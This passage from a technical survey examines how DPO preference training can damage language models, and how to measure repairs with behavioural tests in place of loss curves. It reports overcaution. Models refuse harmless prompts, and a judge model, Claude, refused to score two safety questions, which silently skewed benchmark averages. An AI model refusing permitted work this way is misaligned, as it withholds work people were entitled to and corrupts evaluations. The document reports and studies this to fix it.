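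Staying too close to the reference model can also hurt performance. A higher beta is meant to keep the model closer, and in *LSC-DPO* (2026), DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 19.2% with beta at 0.01 to 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. But lowering beta doesn't always let the model move further from the reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports that a very small beta can make the gradients so weak that the model barely changes.

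### Longer answers

DPO can make answers longer because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and beta is 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05 nats, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and 0.5, so the margin has grown to 0.5 although the model has learned nothing about which content is better. The end-of-sequence token adds to the effect because DPO makes stopping less likely at the end of the short answer and more likely at the end of the long one.

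Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploited length in both summarisation and dialogue. Correcting the loss for length improved win rates by up to 20% after controlling for answer length. Rafailov and colleagues recount that the DPO models in that study kept writing longer answers as training went on, but their true win rate stopped improving after a certain point.

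Later work suggests that much of the extra text is unnecessary. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a variant whose answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and scored better.

Small models are especially prone to this. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a model's own answers predicted their implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better for models that had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest feature that separates the two responses. If so, a small model could learn a difference in length before it learns the intended correction, even in a light repair run.

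Correcting for length does not prevent over-optimisation. With a length penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model still got better and then worse. The penalty can also lower measured quality. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue experiment, it raised DPO's win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% according to a reward model but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so some of that drop may reflect brevity rather than poorer content.

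In pairs built to stop repetition, the rejected response is usually the longer one. The same mechanism would then favour short answers, so a developer should check that the repaired model still completes its tasks.

### Lost accuracy on other tasks

Liu and colleagues call the loss of a model's original abilities during preference training the "alignment tax". A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to fix one kind of failure can affect unrelated skills. For example, IFEval scores were lower after Chen and colleagues' repairs.

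*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance. It tested 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training steps on customer-service tasks. One setting improved results on the airline, retail and banking tasks, with the airline score rising from 0.667 to 0.713. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent lose much of its ability on the airline and retail tasks.

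Training an early version of the agent without a set of instructions that it received in use also lowered its average score, from 0.349 to 0.296. The developers included those instructions in later pairs. Repair pairs should likewise contain the deployed model's system prompt.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of beta and compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to a few test questions. For Llama-2-7B, runs with a wider DPO margin did worse on logic, with a correlation of −0.91. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. The test included only three logic questions, and near some values of beta, a different random seed could change whether Mistral favoured the right answers on average.

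Pollanen also argues that damage from a high beta can persist after beta is lowered. Mistral scored −0.12 on logic after training with beta at 0.02 and then at 0.01, compared with +0.29 after training at 0.01 alone. But the two-stage run had twice as many training steps, which might explain the difference.

### Less reliable confidence

When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the model's answer as its confidence. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

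| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

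In Xie and colleagues' study, DPO made the model's confidence worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This was clearest in mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 even though accuracy rose slightly. The results only partly support their conclusion that DPO made confidence less reliable, because calibration error was lower after DPO than before training, though more than three times that of SFT. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates.

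DPO and SFT affect confidence differently because of their losses. SFT pushes a probability towards the frequency of each label in the data, while DPO keeps widening the gap between right and wrong labels. Xie and colleagues sorted answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the SFT model had an average confidence of 0.755 and was right 75% of the time. The DPO model was right 76% of the time, but its average confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places. DPO mostly failed to correct an existing overconfidence, since the untrained model had the same average confidence in its own second-lowest group and was right only 65% of the time.

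The comparison applies less directly to repair work because the rejected responses in mathematics and trivia were empty strings. An empty string contains no mistake, so these pairs mainly taught the model not to stop immediately. Real wrong answers might have affected the model's confidence differently.

### Less varied answers

The evidence that DPO makes answers less varied is more indirect. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO concentrated predictions on the most likely tokens, which should make sampled answers more alike. Suppose a model begins its answers in one of three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two samples will begin the same way 38% of the time. If training changes the probabilities to 90%, 8% and 2%, that rises to 82%.

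Very concentrated predictions could be harmless in a transcription system, where there is usually one correct output, but not in a writing assistant. They also make some errors harder to catch. A common check is to sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning, but Xie and colleagues note that such checks work less well on models with very concentrated predictions.

### Too many or too few refusals

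If every prompt in a safety dataset is dangerous and every chosen response is a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Preference training can also make a model refuse less, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained models on pairs of similar refusals.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse. They trained a model with DPO on 465 pairs, using five random seeds. The average refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on 655 toxic prompts. In this experiment, DPO reduced unnecessary refusals while only slightly reducing justified ones, but the model still refused far too many harmless prompts.

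### Wrong or biased labels

About two thirds of that improvement depended on how Lyu and Rahmani labelled the pairs. A language model tagged each prompt and answer with features such as the topic, whether the user wanted instructions, and whether the answer was a refusal. Fixed rules then picked the better answer. In the main version, the language model interpreted each prompt once and applied that reading to both answers. In a control, it interpreted the prompt separately for each answer, so the two readings could differ. With the same pairs, the model trained on the main version's labels refused 2.99 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than the one trained on the control's labels. Lyu and Rahmani describe this comparison as exploratory.

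Consistent labels can still be wrong. Under these rules, any informative answer to a how-to question on a sensitive topic counts as harmful, even one that offers a safe alternative. A refusal is then labelled as the better response, so DPO discourages the safe alternative. Labelling can also leave gaps in the training data. When Lyu and Rahmani tested the tagging on 200 prompts, it failed on eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. Prompts that fail this way produce no training pairs.

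A more basic error is to prefer a response that has the same failure as the rejected one. Suppose both answers agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the preferred one is more polite. Training on this pair favours politeness, but not the correct answer, Canberra. If the polite answer also repeats the false claim more fully, training may make that claim more likely. Reading the pairs won't always reveal such a problem, as the rise in sycophancy after Olmo 3's DPO stage showed.

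Small biases in a judge can have large effects because DPO amplifies them. Suppose a judge sees two equally good answers many times and picks the longer one with probability $p$. The loss is lowest when the longer answer's probability, relative to the shorter one's, has been multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If a judge picks the longer of two answers 55% of the time, training to the optimum with beta at 0.1 multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 7. If the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the factor is about 4,800. A short training run may not reach the optimum.

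Asking the judge again doesn't necessarily expose the bias. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study of two judge models whose verdicts were very consistent but depended strongly on the order of the answers.

### Runs that kept or improved general ability

None of these harms is inevitable. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 general preference pairs. They varied beta and the learning rate, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. In chat comparisons, the DPO version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 176 Elo points higher than the SFT version, which corresponds to a 73% win rate.

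However, the best and worst settings for that model were about 295 points apart, and the worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the worst setting would lose to the SFT model in about two thirds of comparisons.

The best learning rate also depended on the goal. Chat quality was highest at 0.0000004, while the average on fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following was highest at five times that rate. The best settings often differed from one fixed test to another, so a good score on one is weak evidence that other abilities are intact.

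A beta of 0.01, the lowest value in the main experiments, gave the best overall results at every model size. So a low beta is not harmful in itself, at least with a suitable learning rate and a large, varied dataset. But for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best settings on the original dataset were the worst of the nine that Mahadik and colleagues tried on UltraFeedback. They trained with each setting only once, so chance may explain some of this reversal.

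## Why are loss curves not enough, and what should be measured?

The training software computes all the DPO-specific metrics it plots by scoring the two fixed answers in each pair under teacher forcing. None of these metrics uses an answer the model wrote during training, so they can't show directly whether the model still produces the failure.

### What each curve measures

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source trainer, defines the metrics in this table:

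| Metric | What it measures | A problem it can reveal | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over recent pairs | Training that isn't separating the pairs at all | Wrong labels, unchanged answers |
| Chosen reward | Average implicit reward of chosen responses | Likelihood displacement | Where the lost probability went |
| Rejected reward | Average implicit reward of rejected responses | Failed answers becoming more likely | Other wordings of the same failure |
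| Margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Very weak or very strong separation | Both responses falling together |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward | Pairs moving in the wrong direction | Failures the model still prefers |
| Log-probabilities | Average log-probability of the tokens in each response | Large drifts in either response | What the model writes instead |
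| Token accuracy | Share of tokens in the chosen response that are the model's top prediction | Damage to ordinary predictions | A wrong first token |

A falling loss shows only that the model increasingly favours the responses labelled as chosen over those labelled as rejected. If a bug swapped the labels in every pair, the loss would fall just as smoothly while the model learned to favour the failures.

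The average loss can also hide pairs that the model hasn't learned. If nine pairs have a margin of 5 and a tenth has a margin of −1, the average loss is 0.137, which is lower than the 0.168 for a batch in which every pair has a margin of 1.7.

The chosen and rejected reward curves are more informative than the loss because they show which response's probability changed. Dividing a reward by beta gives that change in log-probability, in nats. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely, so a flat chosen reward is not a concern.

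A falling chosen reward can be a useful warning. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* lists the final metrics for three of its 16 settings:

| Result on customer-service tasks | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on airline, retail and banking tasks | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Banking score fell to 0.01 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
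| Lost much of its ability on airline and retail tasks | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

A developer who picked the highest margin or accuracy would have chosen the last of these. Across the 16 settings, the sign of the chosen reward was the most useful signal. But this evidence comes from one model and 161 pairs, and a positive chosen reward doesn't guarantee that behaviour has changed.

Token accuracy comes closest to describing greedy decoding, but it is also computed with the true preceding tokens as context. Suppose the chosen response is a 50-token refusal and the model predicts every token correctly except the first. Its token accuracy is 98%, but under greedy decoding it never starts that refusal.

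### A low loss with the failure still preferred

Suppose the reference model gives a failed answer a log-probability 30 nats higher than its correction, and training narrows the gap by 17 nats. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 1.7 and the loss is 0.168, as in the running example. Reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But a gap of 13 nats remains, so the model is still about 440,000 times as likely to write the failed answer as the correction.

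Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the exact condition for a real change in the order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The loss required for this depends heavily on both $c$ and beta:

| Reference model's preference for the rejected response | Loss required with beta at 0.1 | Loss required with beta at 0.01 |
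|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.668 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 | 0.554 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.474 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

Repair data is likely to have large gaps because the model wrote the failed answer, while the correction often came from elsewhere. A longer correction widens the gap.

The condition concerns ranking accuracy by raw log-probability, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Trainers usually log accuracy by implicit reward instead, which counts a pair as correct if the gap has shifted towards the chosen response relative to the reference model, even if the rejected response is still more probable. Chen and colleagues consider the raw version more important in practice, because users receive samples from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference model.

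In one study, researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. This fits Cho's analysis of the simplified loss.

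Chen and colleagues also tested four released chat models, two of them trained with DPO, on pairs from AlpacaFarm. Ranking accuracy by raw log-probability was 40% to 42%. According to their formula, a perfectly optimised model would typically reach 93% to 99%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because chosen responses tend to be longer. With log-probabilities averaged per token, accuracy was 53% to 54%, which is still close to guessing.

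These chat models were still useful, and Chen and colleagues explicitly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model can stop producing a failure without ranking the exact correction in the data above it. It can also rank a pair correctly but write a third answer that contains the same failure. When repairing a model, the raw comparison of likelihoods is best used as a quick diagnosis. If the old failures are still far more likely than the corrections, a low loss is no reason to expect the model's behaviour to change.

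### Why held-out pairs don't solve the problem

Developers usually keep some pairs out of training and compute the same metrics on them. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training pairs, but the test still scores fixed texts.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Pythia 2.8B's answers to 500 prompts with a baseline at several points in a DPO run. At first, the win rate and the ranking accuracy by raw log-probability rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. The loss on test pairs was also still falling, so anyone waiting for it to rise would have stopped training too late.

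He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found the same pattern on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In an RLHF run on the same data, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. The reward model scores the policy's own answers, so its score measures behaviour more directly than accuracy on held-out pairs does, although it can also become misleading.

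He and colleagues were arguing for a method that combines both kinds of feedback, so they had a reason to look for this contrast. Their result still agrees with the earlier one and with the negative correlation between ranking and judged quality in *ECHO*.

No particular gap in log-probability between the two responses marks a safe stopping point either. Using the per-token loss in *ECHO*, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out pairs levelled off within 300 to 500 steps, while the gap in log-probability per token grew to three or four times its value at that point. One token began to take over when the gap was between 13 and 27 nats in OLMo-3, but between 44 and 59 nats in OLMo-2, so a threshold taken from one model would have been useless for the other.

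### The Manacá case

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) gives an unusually clear example of good metrics with no change in behaviour. The report describes two generations of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After SFT, the model complied with harmful requests, and the researchers tried three times to correct this with DPO.

The first attempt used off-policy pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset. The model did not improve, and Menezes and colleagues describe the run as over-optimised. The second attempt was closer to the usual repair recipe, with the model's own harmful answers as rejected responses and good refusals as chosen ones. The third attempt, on the second-generation model, used pairs made by others, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers, but it did not make the model safe either.

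The second attempt had two rounds, both with beta at 0.1:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Chosen reward | about 0 | +0.85 |
| Margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Reward accuracy in training | 56% | about 100% |
| Refusals of held-out harmful requests | no effect | 0 of 16 |

After the second round, the model refused none of the 16 held-out requests and its answers to four of the training prompts had not changed, although every logged measure looked healthy. The chosen reward was positive, so the round would have passed the test that worked best for the tool-calling agent. A reward of 0.85 corresponds to 8.5 nats, so a typical chosen refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, the first model's page on Hugging Face, also reports that DPO left generation unchanged even on training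 prompts.

Menezes and colleagues explain that the training metrics compare two particular texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on which token it generates first. They argue that if the model strongly tends to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can fit the pairs perfectly without changing that first token.

A rough calculation shows how a refusal could become much more likely without changing how the model usually answers. Suppose the model opens with a compliant word 95% of the time and with the first word of a refusal 1% of the time. If the refusal has 50 tokens and its log-probability rises by 8.5 nats, spread evenly over them, each token gains 0.17 nats. The probability of the refusal's opening word then rises from 1% to about 1.2%, so almost every answer still begins by complying, and greedy decoding would still pick the compliant word.

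A simpler explanation is that the training run was too light. Menezes and colleagues call a margin of 1.0 perfect, but margins, unlike accuracy, can exceed 1. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that the log-probability gap between refusal and compliance moved by about 10 nats, which may have been too little to reverse the model's preference. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 0.00001 for adapters like the one they trained, ten times the higher of their two rates. A stronger run might have changed the answers, so the case is better evidence against trusting the metrics than against DPO.

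The test was also small. Zero refusals in 16 attempts rules out a successful repair, but the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 17%.

A dedicated supervised stage did work. It trained the model on refusals of harmful requests, mixed with helpful answers to harmless ones and general instruction data. In the first generation, this raised the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 0% to 75%. The second-generation model refused only about 1% to 3% before this stage. After three rounds of adjustments, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%).

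The 97.2% and the 0 of 16 aren't a fair comparison of SFT and DPO, because they come from different model generations and different tests. The first generation's 75% is the closer comparison, but the two methods still used different training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Designing a behavioural test

To find out whether a repair worked, the developer has to let the model write answers and count the failures. Doing this at every saved checkpoint lets the developer stop training before the answers get worse. The developer should also test the starting model on the same prompts, because a failure rate of 5% could be a large improvement or none at all.

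The test should use the settings that users will encounter, including the system prompt, prompt template, temperature and length limit. The template can have a large effect. When Menezes and colleagues tried Manacá with three chat templates it had not seen in training, the average probability of its generated tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Asked about photosynthesis in one of these templates, the model described a photo.

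The decoding method also affects how much repetition a test finds. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues found that under greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B repeated itself on 27% of prompts before DPO and on at most 37% after it, across a wide range of betas. When they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, only 1% to 3% of the answers from their standard DPO runs were degenerate. A developer who tests with sampling and deploys with greedy decoding could therefore badly underestimate how often the model loops.

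A good test needs several kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | What to count | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the training pairs | The original failure | Whether training changed behaviour at all |
| New prompts that trigger the failure | The original failure | Whether the repair generalises |
| Similar prompts that need the opposite answer | Overcorrection | Whether the model learned a crude rule |
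| Ordinary prompts from real use | Repetition, answers at the length limit, poor answers | Whether other behaviour got worse |
| General benchmarks | Accuracy | Whether the model lost abilities |

In the Sydney example, the second group would contain false beliefs about topics absent from training, not just new wordings about capitals. The third would contain matched controls in which the user is right.

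Without such controls, a test of harmful requests would have favoured an intermediate version of Manacá over a better, later version. The intermediate version refused all 16 harmful requests in a small test, but it also refused 17 of 34 requests that it should have answered. Later changes reduced such mistaken refusals to 9.2% on a larger test.

Developers should save the result for each prompt as well as the total. In another comparison by Menezes and colleagues, Manacá and a model called Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but none of the requests they refused were the same.

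Per-prompt results also make before-and-after comparisons more precise. McNemar's test, which Menezes and colleagues used, counts only the prompts where the two models' outcomes differ. Suppose a repair fixes ten prompts and breaks two others. If the repair had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The same data show which two prompts got worse, which is often more useful than the p-value.

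The best score among many checkpoints is partly luck. If a developer uses 100 prompts to choose among 16 runs, the chosen run's score on those prompts will probably be too high. A separate set of prompts, used only once at the end, avoids this. The tool-calling agent's score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 after DPO, but its developers used the same tasks to choose the setting from 16 candidates, and the training pairs also came from those tasks.

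### Measuring repetition in each answer

Lai and colleagues' repetition rate counts repeated four-token sequences. A common version, Seq-Rep-4, counts words instead:

$$\text{Seq-Rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{number of four-word sequences}}$$

Averaging a repetition score over all answers can hide a collapse. Suppose 2 out of 200 answers loop until the length limit and score 0.95, while the others score 0.005. The average is about 0.014, which looks harmless even though 1% of the answers are unusable. It is better to report how many answers score above a threshold.

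Even a score for a single answer can be too coarse. If the last 100 words of a 1,000-word answer repeat a short phrase, Seq-Rep-4 for the whole answer is only about 0.1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) avoids this by scoring overlapping windows of 32 words. It counts a window as repetitive if it scores 0.30 or more, which typically means the same phrase occurs three times. It counts a failure only if the repetition continues into the next window, which excludes brief and harmless repeats. The threshold comes from transcripts of speech models, so a developer should check it against ordinary answers from the model under repair, since lists, tables and code can contain legitimate repetition.

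The share of answers that reach the length limit is even simpler to measure and can reveal endless text with no exact repetition. The limit needs to be generous, because a low one makes normal long answers look like loops and can stop generation before a real loop begins. Menezes and colleagues first compared models with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off up to 32% of a model's answers, so they repeated the comparison with 1,024.

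Other kinds of collapse need other measures. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) uses Seq-Rep-4 to measure how much repetition the answers contain. It also uses three language models as judges to estimate how many answers fail, checking for sustained repetition, unreadable text and empty answers. The study uses greedy decoding with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

A developer can also score the new model's answers with the starting model. This reveals damage in the SimPO runs from an SFT model, where the repetition test found almost nothing. Li and colleagues report that the answers' average negative log-likelihood under the starting model was 1.35 nats per token after the normal amount of training and 3.86 after three times as much, so the text had become far less likely under that model. Loops can lower this value because a repeated phrase is easy to predict, so unusually high and unusually low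 values are both worth investigating.

### Who decides whether an answer failed?

Simple rules work well for loops and other failures with an exact form, but they are less reliable for content. A search for the word "Canberra" would mark "No, it's Sydney, not Canberra" as correct. Manacá's developers used text patterns that marked six of the final model's 218 answers as failures to refuse. The developers read the six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. Reading every apparent failure and a random sample of apparent successes would catch many such errors.

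For most other content, developers rely on people or another language model to judge answers. People are expensive, and their judgements depend on who they are. Model judges are biased by an answer's length and position, and Menezes and colleagues note that they also tend to favour their own writing. One study they cite found that changing the judge's prompt could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. Another found that model judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do.

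The project's researchers also found a fault that these studies had not described. Their judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions in a general benchmark, whatever answer it received. The evaluation software treated each refusal as a missing score and averaged the other four. Nobody had noticed that this affected eight earlier reports in the project. Evaluations should therefore report a judge's refusals as a separate count, because the questions it refuses may be the ones that matter most.

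Some of these faults are easy to reduce. The developer can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, hide which model wrote each answer, and compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. Using the same judge and prompt before and after training also helps, but it doesn't remove a bias towards length if DPO has made the answers longer.

### How many prompts are enough?

Detecting rare failures takes far more prompts than detecting common ones. If a fraction $p$ of prompts cause a loop, the chance that a test with $n$ random prompts finds none is $(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 1%, a test with 50 prompts misses the problem about 60% of the time.

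The same formula shows how much a clean result can prove. The table gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, when no answer fails:

| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 60% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
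| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero | 5% |

The second column is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. Even after 300 clean answers, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%, which would mean up to 10,000 broken answers a day in a service that writes a million.

These figures hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use. They don't cover kinds of prompt that the test leaves out. A developer who tests only short questions can't conclude anything about long documents, however many questions the test contains.

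Sampling several answers to each prompt is useful, but it doesn't replace a wider range of prompts. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts always fail. With 100 prompts and ten answers to each, a test would almost certainly find a failure in the first case. In the second, it would find none 37% of the time, because extra answers don't help when the 100 prompts include none that fail. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs normally give the same answer, so only new prompts help.

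In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use differences between prompts to predict failures that a test has not yet found. For each prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They transform $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$ and take the ten highest values. In many cases, these values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers can extend the line to predict the value for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

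They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Nobody seems to have tried the method on loops after DPO. That would require many samples per prompt, because a loop has no single text whose probability the developer could compute directly.

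Ordinary sampling may not be enough to measure the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where sampling would take an impractical amount of computation. Repair projects can rarely measure such rates before release, but they can count length-limit and repetition failures in live use, where there are many more answers.

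A practical compromise is to run about 100 prompts at every checkpoint and several thousand on the final candidate. The small test is enough to detect a failed repair or a collapse that affects many answers, and the large one is for finding rare loops. Most of the large test can be automated, with people reading only the longest, most repetitive and least likely answers, and a random sample.

### What loss curves are still good for

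Loss curves take almost no effort to record and can reveal a faulty run before anyone generates an answer. If the loss does not start at about 0.693, the model in training and its reference model already differ, perhaps because the developer loaded the wrong checkpoint. Sudden spikes in the loss or the gradient suggest that the learning rate is too high. If the loss rises on held-out pairs while it falls on training pairs, the model is memorising.

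A flat loss curve is also informative. In the first round of Manacá's second DPO attempt, the margin was about 0.006, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.690. Training had barely changed the model, so there was little reason to expect different answers.

The curves can also help compare runs that use the same data, loss and beta. If one of these runs has a sharply lower chosen reward, that is a reason to test its checkpoint early and to include more unrelated prompts. Once the curves look normal, the next step is to generate answers. For Manacá's second round, 16 held-out requests were enough to show that the repair had failed.

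## Which changes to the training reduce the damage?

Each remedy for DPO's damage addresses a particular cause. For example, an anchor stops the chosen response from becoming less likely, but it doesn't prevent further updates after the model has learned the preference. The right remedy therefore depends on what has gone wrong in the generated text.

### Holding the chosen response in place

In the running example, the loss is 0.168 even if the correction about Canberra has become 3 nats less likely, as long as the agreement about Sydney has become 20 nats less likely. The simplest protection is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*:

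$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the supervised term and $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, put a penalty inside the DPO loss instead. Their version, DPO-Positive, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big).$$

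The penalty is zero unless the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. The table shows what the losses do to the pair above, with beta at 0.1, $\alpha$ at 1, $\lambda$ at 5 and a chosen response of 20 tokens:

| Loss | Upward push on chosen response | Downward push on rejected response | Change in loss if both fall by another 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
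| DPO with supervised term | 0.065 | 0.015 | +1.0 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.270 | 0.045 | +9.2 |

Both anchors penalise making the chosen and rejected responses less likely together, but an anchor can be too strong. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the two gradients have lengths 3 and 5 and a cosine of 0.8, so the chosen response becomes more likely only if the upward push is more than 1.33 times the downward one. Above 2.08 times, the rejected response becomes more likely too. The ratios in the table are about 4 and 6, so on such a pair either anchor would briefly make the rejected response more likely. DPO-Positive limits this because its penalty switches off once the chosen response is back at its original log-probability. The supervised term keeps pushing the chosen response up, though more weakly as the probabilities of its tokens approach 1.

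Later tests partly support adding the supervised term. In *ECHO*, it prevented degenerate samples better than DPO-Positive, though most of the displaced probability still went to one token. Razin and colleagues restored more refusals by filtering the pairs than by adding a supervised term. The supervised term and DPO-Positive both add almost no computation, because DPO already computes the chosen response's log-probability.

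Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, replace the DPO loss altogether. In the notation used here, their loss, called MIO, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1+e^{-\Delta_w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{\Delta_w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{\Delta_l}).$$

The first two terms are lowest when $\Delta_w$ is $\log 2$, meaning the chosen response has become twice as likely. The push against the rejected response fades as that response becomes less likely. Lv and colleagues report that MIO reduces the late fall in chosen likelihood and matches or beats other methods on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. But such a gentle loss has a weakness for repair. If the reference model prefers the failed answer by 30 nats, both pushes will almost vanish long before the model being trained comes to prefer the chosen answer.

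### Limiting how far the loss pushes

Raising beta is the best-known way to restrain DPO. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, compared four values from 0.02 to 0.2 at the same learning rate. With a higher beta, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell less, and the gap between them widened less. But the chosen response still became less likely in all four runs, so raising beta reduced the displacement but didn't prevent it.

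Lowering the learning rate can greatly reduce the damage. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, DPO cut Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* repeats this experiment at a fifth of the learning rate. The refusal rate fell only to 77.0%, even though the batches were half as large and the model therefore received more updates. Other details may have differed, but the high learning rate probably caused much of the original damage.

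#### A fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a loss called IPO to stop the endless push that unanimous labels cause. It gives the gap a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

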